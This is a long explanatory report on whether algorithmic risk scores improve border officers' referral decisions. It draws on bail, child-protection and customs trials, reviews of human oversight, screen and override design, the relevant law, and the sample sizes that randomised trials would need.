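2. Chance formed the groups, so apart from sampling error each contains the same number of people who would not offend if released. Call this unknown number G.
3. Everyone in G either goes free or gets cash bail needlessly. The false positives are therefore G − 630 without the score and G − 650 with it.
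4. Subtracting one from the other gives (G − 650) − (G − 630) = −20. The unknown number cancels out.

The court can tell that the score prevented 20 needless demands for bail, but not how many there were in either group. At a border, the same subtraction gives the difference in misses, because the agency can count its false positives but not its misses.

The argument depends on two further conditions. First, the score must not affect a defendant's behaviour except through the judge's decision. This would no longer hold if the judge told defendants their scores. Second, seeing scores in some cases must not change how the judge decides the others. To make the second condition more plausible, the researchers analysed only first arrests.

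### What the score changed in Dane County

The real trial, introduced earlier, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. For two and a half years, the court received a score for half of the eligible defendants (Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county memo). The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new offences and new violent offences. A formula then turns these predictions into a recommendation for or against cash bail. A team led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab submitted its final report in January 2024 (Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The error rates below come from the separate analysis of interim data by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

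The judge made the same decision as the formula in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% after seeing it, so the judge paid some attention to the score. But the share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25%, and neither misses nor false positives changed significantly. The researchers describe these estimates as fairly precise, so there was probably no large improvement. However, the trial covered only one judge.

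As an earlier section noted, using the formula alone would have needlessly imposed cash bail on more people than the judge did. How much this counts against the formula depends on w, which is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. The judge alone was clearly better than the formula if w was at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 for violent offences. At lower values, the data could not show which was better. The agency at the invented border acted as though a miss were at least 132 times as bad as a needless referral, which makes w less than 0.01. The judge's advantage over the formula is therefore little evidence of whether an officer would beat a score by a border agency's standards.

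### Judges who override the score

An override improves a decision only if the official has information that the algorithm lacks, or weighs the same facts better. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the judge reliably chose the right recommendations to reject.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a larger study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found a similar result for most judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. An agency that let everyone override freely would therefore mostly add errors, but banning overrides would lose this minority's better decisions.

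Overrides can also make decisions less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. These overrides helped widen the racial gap in detention after the state introduced a risk score.

Judges may also return to their old habits. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced a risk score overnight. Detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months. Violent offences before trial did not increase, though there were some signs that non-violent ones did. Evaluators who measured only the first few weeks of a border pilot could mistake a temporary reaction for a lasting change.

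In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on courts and likewise concludes that algorithmic risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### When people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to do better when creating something, such as a piece of writing.

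The face-matching experiment described earlier fits this pattern. The algorithm's advice made participants more accurate, but not as accurate as the algorithm alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, advice with this effect is still better than no advice.

The meta-analysis also found that people and machines working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. Grimon and Mills think this helps to explain the result in Colorado, where workers knew that the score ignored the new allegation and that they had to judge the allegation themselves. But the tendency did not hold in Dane County, where the judge made fewer needless demands for bail than the formula would have, and still gained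 nothing from seeing its output.

### Can human oversight correct an algorithm?

Governments often answer worries about algorithms by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that take this approach. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress the official's discretion, and a few require "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining the term.

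Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms all assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes. Most research suggests that people can't do so reliably, and that they follow bad advice as well as reject good advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Oversight can then do harm by making a poor algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and by letting the agency and the seller blame the official using it when something goes wrong.

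The call workers in Allegheny County are evidence against the first part of this argument, and Green acknowledges them as an exception. The later Colorado trial is stronger evidence because it was randomised and measured harm to children. It does not quite refute Green, though, because it shows that workers made better decisions with the score than without it, but not that they caught the score's mistakes. A well-chosen score can improve decisions even if its users are poor at detecting its errors.

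Green's remedy is also compatible with the Colorado result. He would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval. A favourable trial would supply some of that evidence. A border agency therefore has to measure how well its officers override scores, because having the right to override does not show that they will use it well.

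### From the office and the courtroom to the border

The Colorado result may apply better to staff who study passenger data before a flight lands than to officers in the booth. The score helped most in cases that the team found difficult or discussed for 15 minutes. A booth officer with less than a minute per traveller may have no attention to spare for the clues that a score is supposed to bring out, and no chance to open the records that let Allegheny's workers notice a wrong score.

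The Colorado score summarised the history for workers who already had the allegation. A border score could similarly summarise travel records while the officer concentrates on the traveller's answers. This would help only if the answers reveal something, which is less certain for a short conversation with a tourist than for a teacher's report of bruises.

Border violations are also far rarer than the outcomes in these trials. In the Dane County data, 18% of defendants missed a court date, 25% faced a new charge and 5% faced a violent one. A trial as large as Colorado's would include about five violators at the invented border, where one traveller in a thousand is a violator. Rarity also makes faults harder to notice. If a software error cut a score's hit rate from 1.25% to 0.75%, an officer who referred ten flagged travellers a shift would find one fewer violator every 20 shifts and would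 be unlikely to suspect the software.

A score that reduces misses during a six-month trial at the border may do less a year later, even if officers keep using it the same way, because smugglers can adapt. They can hire couriers with clean travel histories, or send several people and see whom officers stop. Adapting is harder for defendants, who can't change their criminal records, and for families, who usually don't know that a score exists.

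Finally, social workers and judges sometimes learn that they missed a danger. Children in the Colorado trial were reported 2.2 times on average, so a team that had left a child in danger might well hear about the family again. A court knows when a defendant fails to appear. A border officer who lets a smuggler through usually doesn't find out, and so has little chance to learn from experience which low scores to distrust.

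## Designing the work shared by officer and score

Border officers seldom have 15 minutes to discuss a case, and they rarely learn what they missed. An agency can do little about either problem, but it decides what actions a score may lead to, when the officer sees it, what the screen shows and what the officer has to record. Researchers have tested few of these choices at a border. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks or from arithmetic, so it can suggest which design to try first but can't show that the design will work at a border.

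### What a high score may lead to

A high score could lead to extra questions, a referral to secondary inspection or a refusal of entry. Refusal is the easiest to rule out. At the hypothetical border from earlier sections, 1,000 of 1,000,000 travellers are in violation, and the score flags 20,000 people, 250 of them violators. Refusing everyone it flags would turn back 79 innocent people for each violator, and the agency would never learn which of them were violators, as with visa refusals.

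Asking flagged travellers extra questions takes officers much less time than referring them to secondary inspection. If two extra questions take 40 seconds and a secondary inspection takes 20 minutes, questioning all 20,000 flagged travellers takes about 220 hours of officers' time, and inspecting them all takes about 6,700 hours.

The questions' value depends on how well the answers help officers tell violators from innocent travellers. Suppose that after questioning, officers release half of the innocent travellers but only a tenth of the violators. They then refer about 10,100 people and find 225 violations, compared with 150 violations in 20,000 referrals without the score. But if the answers don't help and officers release half of both groups, they refer 10,000 people and find 125 violations. The agency would probably have found more violations by skipping the questions and referring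 the 10,000 travellers with the highest scores.

In Canada, staff at the targeting centre decide before a passenger lands whether to issue a target, which tells airport officers to refer the passenger. They first check government databases and sometimes social media, according to NSIRA. In 2019–20 they issued targets for only 15% of the passengers they assessed this way. At a land crossing nobody has time for such checks. A sensible rule there might be for the officer to question a flagged traveller and refer them unless the officer can give a reason not to.

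### Fitting the threshold to secondary inspection

Take a port with six inspection bays, where an inspection lasts 20 minutes on average. The bays can handle at most 18 people an hour. A standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying inspection times, gives these average waits:

| Referrals per hour | Share of time bays are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 80% | 9 minutes |
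| 17.1 | 95% | 58 minutes |

Fewer than three extra referrals an hour add about 50 minutes to everyone's wait. If the threshold is set so that referrals fill every bay, each traveller referred by mistake waits longer.

Flagged travellers also can't take all the referral places. Suppose the port aims for 14 referrals an hour, and four of them are mandatory or random, which leaves ten. Suppose also that its booths clear 360 travellers an hour and the score flags 2% of them, or about seven. Officers who refer all seven have three places left for their own suspicions, but without a score they would refer about seven people an hour on suspicion. So the agency has to raise the threshold or let officers release some flagged travellers.

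The threshold could also rise at busy times and fall at quiet ones. This makes good use of the inspection bays, but a smuggler who knows about it will cross at a busy time. A fixed threshold avoids that problem but lengthens the queue at those times, and officers may respond by quietly releasing people. In either case the system should store the threshold and the length of the queue with each decision. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an officer released a flagged traveller for lack of suspicion or for lack of space.

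### Should officers judge before they see the score?

An officer who sees the score first can use it to choose questions, but it may also affect how the officer interprets the answers. In Howard and colleagues' face-comparison experiment, seeing an algorithm's decision first changed how people rated the same faces. An officer who judges first may be reluctant to change that judgement. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants who had called their own answer definite rarely switched to the algorithm's answer, even when it was right. Each experiment suggests a drawback of one order, but neither compared the two orders.

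Having officers judge first also creates a record of what they would have done without the flag. If an officer sees the flag before referring a traveller, nobody can tell whether it affected the decision. But if entering a first judgement took two seconds per traveller, it would add up to 16 minutes in a shift with 480 travellers.

A quicker arrangement is to hide the score for one traveller in 20, chosen at random, until the officer has entered "refer" or "release". That affects 24 travellers a shift and takes less than a minute in total. These first judgements are only a rough guide to how officers would perform without a score, because officers are used to having one and may take extra care when they have to decide before seeing it.

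The system could also prompt officers only when they are about to release someone it has flagged. At the invented border, this would produce about nine prompts a shift, and only one in 95 would concern a violator. The larger problem is that these prompts can only add referrals, so they may reduce misses but can't reduce false positives. Canada's agency wants its indicator to reduce false positives, and for that the system must also be able to prompt officers to reconsider a referral they are about to make.

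### What the screen shows

A numerical score gives an officer the most information. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw a similarity score were less inclined to accept a match than people who saw only a verdict. But they could check the score against the two photos in front of them, and an officer can't check a risk score that way. A score of 87 out of 100 is also easy to mistake for an 87% chance of a violation, when the true chance for a flagged traveller at the invented border is 1.25%.

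A plain flag is quicker to read, but it makes a traveller just above the threshold look the same as the riskiest one of the day. Three or four bands would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the screen showed the hit rate for each, such as "about 1 in 80 of these travellers had a violation". The agency should be careful with the top band. Allegheny County's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the strongest warning, and they investigated most of the families flagged with it by mistake.

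The evidence on showing officers the reasons for a score is mixed. An explanation made little difference to Dutch police officers, while customs inspectors in Madagascar seem to have found more fraud when a comment gave a specific price or weight. This may be because inspectors can check a price against an invoice, while "travel history contributed to this score" gives an officer little to check. The screen should show reasons that the officer can check at the booth. If a flag rests on a number plate linked to an old seizure, for example, the officer can ask when the driver bought the car.

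Telling officers the reason for a target can also narrow their attention. NSIRA looked at 12 of the Canadian agency's scenarios, or screening rules, and found that many had led officers to problems other than the one that justified the target. Officers who searched only for the stated problem would have missed the others.

Deciding whether to show officers low scores is harder. Showing them could help compliant travellers cross faster, as Canada's agency hopes, but it could also make officers less vigilant. In the earlier example, showing low scores led to 30 more misses and about 8,900 fewer needless referrals.

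That may be a good trade. It reduces the total harm from errors unless a miss is more than about 300 times as bad as a needless referral, and officers at the invented border already make 132 needless referrals for each violation they find. The case against showing low scores is stronger if smugglers can learn to obtain them. Hiding low scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because officers who see a flag for every high score will soon treat a blank screen as a low score.

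### What the officer can see and the model can't

An officer can smell fresh glue, notice that a car sits low on its wheels, or hear two passengers give different accounts of their trip. None of this is in the database. These observations and the score are more useful when the officer combines them.

Suppose an officer notices something that is ten times as common among violators as among innocent travellers. A flagged traveller's odds of being in violation are 1 to 79, so the observation raises them to 10 to 79, a probability of about 11%. An unflagged traveller's odds start at about 1 to 1,300, so the same observation raises the probability to only 0.8%. The officer should search the first traveller well before the second.

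This calculation works only if the score doesn't already include what the officer observed. If the score is high because the driver has never crossed before, and the officer then becomes suspicious for the same reason, the officer counts that fact twice. Officers therefore need to know what goes into the score, though not necessarily its exact weights.

Officers also need a chance to observe travellers themselves. NSIRA notes that self-service kiosks at Canadian airports have reduced officers' ability to assess travellers in person, and that the border agency therefore relies more on assessments made before arrival. Officers who make the final decision without talking to the traveller have little to add to the score.

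### Overrides and the British IPIC tool

Officers can override a score by releasing someone it flagged or by referring someone it did not. If one choice takes more work than the other, tired officers will tend towards the easier one.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) uses hand-written rules rather than machine learning to recommend people for steps such as removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International claimed in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, so rejecting one took more effort.

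The Home Office's training manuals, which it released with many passages blacked out, support this claim. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes them. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation picks a reason from a menu and updates other case records so that the system doesn't recommend the person again, while one who accepts it gives no reason. Under the rules for preparing removals, staff have 20 days to change a rejection and five to change an acceptance.

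According to the manuals, the reasons help the Home Office find faults in the rules or the data. This is sensible, but it works only for mistakes that caseworkers notice. Caseworkers leave no explanation when they accept a wrong recommendation, and these are the mistakes that can lead to someone's detention or removal. The guidance on how to review a recommendation is also thin. For one set of rules, it consists of little more than instructions to check the person's details and accept only appropriate recommendations.

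The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Privacy International's documents show that the form favours acceptance, but not how much this changes decisions. The Home Office could measure the effect by requiring some teams to give a reason for both choices and comparing their acceptance rates with other teams' rates. Managers can already use IPIC to generate reports on what staff did with recommendations. Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly. IPIC was still in use in October 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026).

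At a booth, officers could tap one reason on a list for each traveller the score flags, so that referring and releasing the traveller take equal effort. With about ten flags a shift, this would take little time. Officers should also give a reason when they refer an unflagged traveller. Requiring a reason for every unflagged traveller they release would add over 450 taps a shift, and officers would soon tap without thinking. Releasing unflagged travellers will therefore always be slightly easier than referring them, which is one reason to keep random inspections.

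### Decisions that nobody could check

Officers' reasons are useful only if someone can examine them later. NSIRA reviewed Canada's air passenger targeting as it operated between November 2020 and September 2021 and found the records too poor for anyone to do this, especially where people rather than software had chosen the passengers.

In the manual method, officers pick a flight they consider risky and then pick passengers from its list, relying on their own idea of what makes a traveller risky. They did not have to write down their reasons, so NSIRA could not verify that these selections complied with the Customs Act, and its finding of compliance covers only the automated method. NSIRA tried to work out the reasons from 59 of these targets, but it could clearly identify the offence the officer had in mind in only 29.

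The automated method compares every passenger with written scenarios, so NSIRA could at least read the criteria. It found that the agency's documents did not justify the indicators in 11 of the 12 scenarios it sampled. Four relied on information more than five years old, and for nine the agency could not find one or more of the documents it had cited. One scenario relied on speculation in a newspaper opinion piece. Some indicators of behaviour, such as travelling on a passport, were so broad that they hardly narrowed the choice of passengers, so the scenario depended largely on details such as national origin.

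NSIRA did not find that manual triage was less accurate. About a quarter of all targets led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence, and among the sampled scenarios the share ranged from 4.8% to 72.7%. The border agency did not track the results of random referrals, so these rates could not be compared with chance. The review does suggest that outsiders can find faults in automated rules, a benefit that doesn't depend on the rules' accuracy. An agency that wants to compare officers with a score has to record officers' unaided choices as carefully as it records the score's results.

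### Training and feedback

Officers who see the score only in normal use get almost no practice at recognising its mistakes. Trainers can provide that practice by deliberately giving wrong scores to cases whose right answer they know. Airport X-ray screeners already train in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The planted errors need to include both false flags and falsely low scores. If trainers plant only false flags, officers will learn to distrust flags, and their misses will rise. The exercise should also include plenty of correct scores, since an officer who rejects every score would otherwise pass. Trainers should not plant wrong scores on real travellers, because an innocent person might be searched or a smuggler released. They can instead use recorded cases, or covert testers like those the American border agency sends through its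 ports.

Tests with planted errors measure a team's performance more precisely than an individual's. If an officer recognises 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that officer's true rate runs from about 46% to 88%. If 50 officers recognise 700 of 1,000, the interval for the group is about 67% to 73%, if the results are independent. The agency can use the group figure to compare two screen designs before it tries either at a port.

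Officers also need to hear what secondary inspection found. US Customs had supervisors go over each fruitless search with the inspector, and such searches fell sharply, although the agency changed other things too. But results from referrals alone reveal only false positives. To find out whether officers are right to release flagged travellers, the agency has to inspect some of those travellers too.

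Suppose officers at the invented border release 10,000 flagged travellers a year, and a computer sends a random 1,000 of them to secondary inspection anyway. These inspections should find about 12 violators if the officers' overrides are no better than chance, and about six if the officers are releasing people with half the average risk. These counts are close enough that one year's figures could easily mislead, so the agency would need to pool data from several years or ports.

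Officers also need a way to report wrong records, because a risk score that draws on those records will repeat the errors until someone corrects them. Britain's border force replaced a watchlist system in October 2024 without giving officers a proper way to do this, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 corrections to a team that could no longer make them. After the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system, officers raised more than 6,500 problems by March 2026, and the Home Office removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

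### Signs that the arrangement is failing

An agency can watch for several patterns in its records, though each can also have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officers almost never release a flagged traveller | Questions at the booth reveal little | Test officers with planted false flags |
| The hit rate among flagged travellers falls over time | Chance, or fewer violators crossing | Compare it with random inspections from the same months |
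| Hit rates differ between groups | The groups differ in risk | Compare how often officers search each group, and inspect some low-scoring travellers from each |
| Officers stop referring unflagged travellers | The score now captures what officers used to notice | Look at first judgements made while the score was hidden |

Suppose an officer sees 200 flags in 20 shifts. If there were good reason to release even one flagged traveller in 20, the officer should have released about ten, and a record with no releases suggests that the officer is no longer deciding. A falling hit rate takes longer to interpret because monthly results vary by chance. If officers at the invented border refer everyone the score flags, they find about 21 violations a month, but chance alone could produce anything from 12 to 30. Real declines can still be fast. NSIRA found that Canada's scenarios matched far fewer travellers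 and produced fewer results than in the previous year, after the pandemic had changed who was flying.

The last sign in the table matters most for the future of the score. If it appears, later versions of the model would learn almost entirely from travellers the model had already flagged.

Monitoring by group requires data that agencies may be reluctant to collect or publish. CBSA has compared referral rates for air travellers by continent of citizenship, but it blacked out the figures in the published evaluation. NSIRA recommends that a unit separate from the targeting centre analyse demographic data, so that the officers who choose passengers don't see it.

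The agency should decide in advance which results would make it switch the score off. The Home Office says that in August 2023 it stopped using a tool for reviewing the GPS tags of people on immigration bail, because there was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes that the Home Office stopped using it, citing a Home Office letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

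### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if authorities use it to assess the risk posed by a person entering the EU. Article 14 requires such a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people, so a simple screening rule may fall outside it.

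These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields that include migration. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date. Some border systems may have longer, because the original 2024 text of the AI Act gave AI components of the EU's large migration databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

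The EU Court's 2022 judgment in case C-817/19, on airline booking records, requires a person to review each automated match before authorities act on it. Governments must give reviewers clear criteria and keep records that allow checks. The judgment also rules out self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human review. It interprets the directive on passenger records, so it does not directly govern a score for drivers at a land crossing.

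Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four impact levels and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest. Departments determine the level with a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Canada Border Services Agency has published the results for its export dashboard and for an app that lets people under immigration supervision report remotely by facial recognition.

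None of these rules sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of overrides, so an agency can comply with them and still have officers who accept every flag.

### One shift at a land port

In this invented example, an officer works one of six booths for eight hours and sees 480 travellers, each in a separate car. The screen shows a flag, with a reason, for about 2% of them. For one traveller in 20, any flag appears only after the officer has entered a first judgement. The officer must question flagged travellers and give a reason for referring or releasing them.

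During the shift the score flags ten travellers. The officer refers six of them to secondary inspection and releases four, but the computer sends one of those four to inspection as a check. The officer refers another seven travellers on suspicion alone. Three more go to inspection for paperwork and one is selected at random. That makes 18 inspections, or six hours of work at 20 minutes each. With six booths and six bays, this booth's share is one bay, which is busy for 75% of the shift.

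The table shows six of the 480 decisions.

| Time | Screen | What the officer learns | Decision and recorded reason | Result added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:12 | Flag: plate linked to a 2024 drug seizure | The driver bought the car last month and has the papers | Release: "vehicle has changed owner" | Records team corrects the entry for the plate |
| 09:40 | Flag: third short trip this week | The driver gives two different accounts of the trips | Refer: "inconsistent answers" | Full search finds nothing, a false positive |
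| 10:55 | No flag | A door panel is loose and smells of fresh glue | Refer: "signs of alteration" | Covert tester with simulated drugs, so a passed test rather than a hit |
| 13:20 | Blank until the officer enters "release", then a flag: first crossing in a borrowed car | The driver has a letter from the owner | Release: "answer explains flag" | Computer selects the car for a check, which finds nothing |
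| 15:05 | No flag | Nothing unusual | Computer orders a random inspection, so no reason needed | Nothing found, and the result counts towards the estimate of misses |
| 15:50 | Flag: unusual route | The driver's answers do not explain it, and the wait for secondary is 50 minutes | Release: "no space in secondary" | Unknown |

With each decision the system also stores the score, the version of the model, the threshold and the length of the queue. The 15:50 entry would be easy to leave out, since it doesn't reflect well on the port. Without it, the agency's files would suggest that the officer disagreed with the score, when the officer had nowhere to send the driver.

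No real traveller in this shift turns out to be in violation, which is the usual result. At the invented border's rates, an officer who makes 13 referrals a shift, on suspicion or after a flag, would find a violator in about one shift in seven.

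## Running a trial that would settle the comparison

If an officer finds a violator in only one shift in seven, the officer can't tell whether a score helps, and a short pilot can't show it either. A useful trial has to cover hundreds of shifts and show the officer the score in a randomly chosen set of them.

Researchers have started similar trials with goods. *Introducing anonymity and third-party information to combat customs tax evasion in Pakistan*, a project description from the International Growth Centre (IGC) in London, covers the Pakistani trial of customs risk software mentioned earlier and gives an end date of 31 March 2026. The IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial in Paraguay of an algorithm that predicts import tax evasion. That project was due to end in September 2026, and neither description gives any findings.

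### The randomised trial, step by step

At a land port with several lanes, a trial with travellers could run as follows:

1. The agency registers the outcomes it will count and the analysis it will run.
2. Before each shift, a computer picks at random the lanes in which officers will see the score. Watchlist matches stay visible in every lane.
3. In the other lanes, the software computes the score and stores it without showing it.
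4. Officers refer or release travellers as usual. Secondary inspectors give everyone the same full search, without knowing which kind of lane the traveller came from or why the officer referred them.
5. The computer sends a random sample of released travellers, from both kinds of lane, to the same search.

The stored scores show which travellers the software would have flagged in the lanes where officers work without it. If those officers already refer most of these travellers, using the score would add little.

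Secondary inspectors shouldn't know the reason for a referral because knowing it could change how hard they look. Suppose they find 90% of hidden goods when they know the computer flagged a car, and 60% otherwise. The score would then seem to increase finds by half even if officers referred the same cars with or without it. In Colorado's child protection trial, the investigators who visited families did not have the tool, according to Grimon and Mills. At a border, though, an inspector who isn't told about a loose door panel may miss what is behind it. The agency could tell inspectors where to look without saying whether an officer or the score raised the suspicion.

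The analysis plan for *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* is a good model for registration. It defines a declaration as high-risk if inspection raises the tax due by more than 2% and by more than 100,000 rupees. To account for officers who have access to the software but don't open it, the main analysis compares officers by whether they had access, and a secondary one estimates the effect of actual use. A border trial should do the same, because officers who choose to consult a score may be more careful anyway.

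### What the randomised trial can identify

At a hypothetical port, 6 in every 10,000 travellers are in violation. Officers alone have a hit rate of 2.2%, the same as the manual rules at Sydney Airport. With the score, their hit rate doubles to 4.4%.

| Per 10,000 travellers | Officers alone | Officers with score |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 45 | 45 |
| Violations found | 1 | 2 |
| False positives | 44 | 43 |
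| Misses | 5 | 4 |

The agency can count everything in this table except the misses. By the subtraction described earlier, each additional violation found means one fewer missed, so the agency needs the random searches only to estimate the total number of misses.

The trial provides less evidence about the score alone, because officers make the final decision in every lane. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a trial can only put bounds on how well an algorithm would do by itself. Suppose a million travellers pass through the lanes with the score, and it flags 4,500 of them. Officers refer 3,000 of the flagged travellers, finding 150 violators, and release the other 1,500. They find another 50 violators among travellers they refer on their own suspicion. Referring only the travellers the score flagged would have found at least 150 violators, and might have found many more, because nobody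 searched the 1,500 who were released.

A modest number of extra searches narrows this range. If inspectors search a random 500 of the 1,500 and find 15 violators, the best estimate is that the score alone would have found 195, with a 95% confidence interval of about 175 to 224. Officers using the score found 200, which is within that interval, so neither method would be clearly better.

### The paired alternative

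In a paired design, every officer records a decision, sees the score and may then revise it. Inspectors search every traveler whom the officer wanted to refer at either step. The agency can then see the result of every changed decision, including those that would have released a violator after the officer saw a low score.

This design needs far fewer travellers because it compares two decisions about the same person. The usual analysis, McNemar's test, uses only the cases where the two decisions differ. The Pakistani plan uses this test to compare two risk systems on the same declarations. Suppose revising lets officers at the invented port find 1.2 violators per 10,000 travellers whom they would have missed, but makes them release 0.2 whom they would have found. The trial would then need about 110,000 travellers, roughly a quarter as many as the randomised trial.

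However, a first judgement made just before the score appears is only a rough guide to how officers would decide without one. The design also can't show whether seeing a flag first would have led officers to ask better questions. And since inspectors search everyone referred at either step, an officer who changes a referral to a release takes no real risk.

The randomised trial is therefore the better basis for deciding whether to adopt a score. Running the paired design for a few extra shifts is useful for finding out which kinds of advice officers follow and whether they are right to follow it.

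### How many travellers the trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% power at 5% significance. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the values for the chosen significance and power. To tell a hit rate of 2.2% from one of 4.4%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0215 + 0.0421) / 0.000484, or about 1,030 referrals per group.

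| Question at the invented port | Rates to tell apart | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Do officers refer half as many innocent people? | 0.44% and 0.22% of travellers | 10,700 travellers |
| Does the hit rate double? | 2.2% and 4.4% of referrals | 1,030 referrals, from about 230,000 travellers |
| Do random searches show fewer misses? | 5 and 4 per 10,000 released | 705,000 random inspections |

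If an officer sees 480 travellers a shift, the trial could detect a halving of false positives after about 22 shifts in each group. Detecting a doubled hit rate would take about 480 shifts in each group, or 80 days at a port with six lanes and two shifts a day. If officers make the same number of referrals in both groups, researchers could also calculate the fall in misses from the same 80 days of data, by subtraction.

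Measuring the same fall directly would take 1.41 million random searches across the two groups, or 470,000 hours of work at 20 minutes per search.

Subtraction requires a large trial if the agency wants to cut false positives without missing more violators, as Canada's agency does. Suppose the score lets officers halve their referrals and still find one violator per 10,000 travellers. To rule out, with the same power, that they now find a fifth fewer, the trial needs about 3.9 million travellers in each group, far more than it needs to compare false positives. The port with six lanes would need nearly four years, and 15 such ports would need about three months.

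These figures treat referrals as independent, but some officers are better than others, so one officer's referrals tend to have similar results. If the agency assigns the score by officer, it has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of referrals per officer. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much officers differ. It is 0 if they are all equally good and 1 if each officer's referrals all end the same way. With 50 referrals per officer and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs about 2,040 referrals from 41 officers in each group instead of 1,030. With 200 referrals per officer it needs about 5,130, from 26 officers. However long it runs, it needs at least 21 officers in each group.

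Assigning the score by lane and shift largely avoids this problem, because each officer works both with and without the score. The trial then needs a larger sample only to allow for similarities between referrals in the same shift, and the increase is small because an officer at this port makes only about two referrals a shift.

The Pakistani trial's registration doesn't state the smallest effect it could detect, but the formula can estimate it roughly. The trial planned about 4,200 fully inspected declarations and 48 officers per group. With a ρ of 0.02, a trial of that size could distinguish a fraud rate of 3% from one of 5%, but would probably miss a smaller improvement.

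### Cheaper evidence on misses

Covert tests need the smallest samples. About 150 tests in each group could be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. That would still be a large programme by past standards, since GAO counted only 213 covert tests at American land ports in six years. Seven of these tested whether officers could detect radiation, and officials said they had too few tests of some kinds for a full analysis.

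Covert tests are especially good for checking whether low scores make officers careless. The agency can send a tester with a hidden package through many lanes, while a computer randomly sets each officer's screen to show a low score or none. But because the agency chooses the score, these tests can't measure how often real smugglers would get a low one.

The agency could also pool random searches from many ports. Doing 1.41 million searches in a year would take about 35 a day at each of the 110 American land ports, roughly what US Customs did at its large ports in the 1990s. CBP later kept its sample size secret, but GAO reported that the sample left effectively no sampling error in the yearly national compliance rate. But small ports would struggle to do 35 searches a day, and an average over all ports can hide a score's failure at quiet crossings if it works at busy ones.

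Another option is to count a more common violation, such as undeclared purchases. If officers miss these on 1% of the travellers they release, about 35,000 random inspections per group could detect a fall to 0.8%. Detecting the same 20% reduction from 5 to 4 per 10,000 would take twenty times as many searches. The result would be good evidence about smuggled weapons only if the score and the officers detect both violations in the same way, and a person with undeclared perfume may look nothing like an arms smuggler in the data.

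### Randomising the order of a roll-out

An agency that has already decided to introduce a score everywhere can still test it during the roll-out. It usually can't equip all ports at once, so it can choose at random the order in which they get the score. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial.

Canada's agency could do this when it extends its indicator beyond the six pilot ports. If the other 111 crossings had yet to receive it, a one-year trial could look like this:

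| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 ports in group A | No score | Score | Score | Score |
| 37 ports in group B | No score | No score | Score | Score |
| 37 ports in group C | No score | No score | No score | Score |

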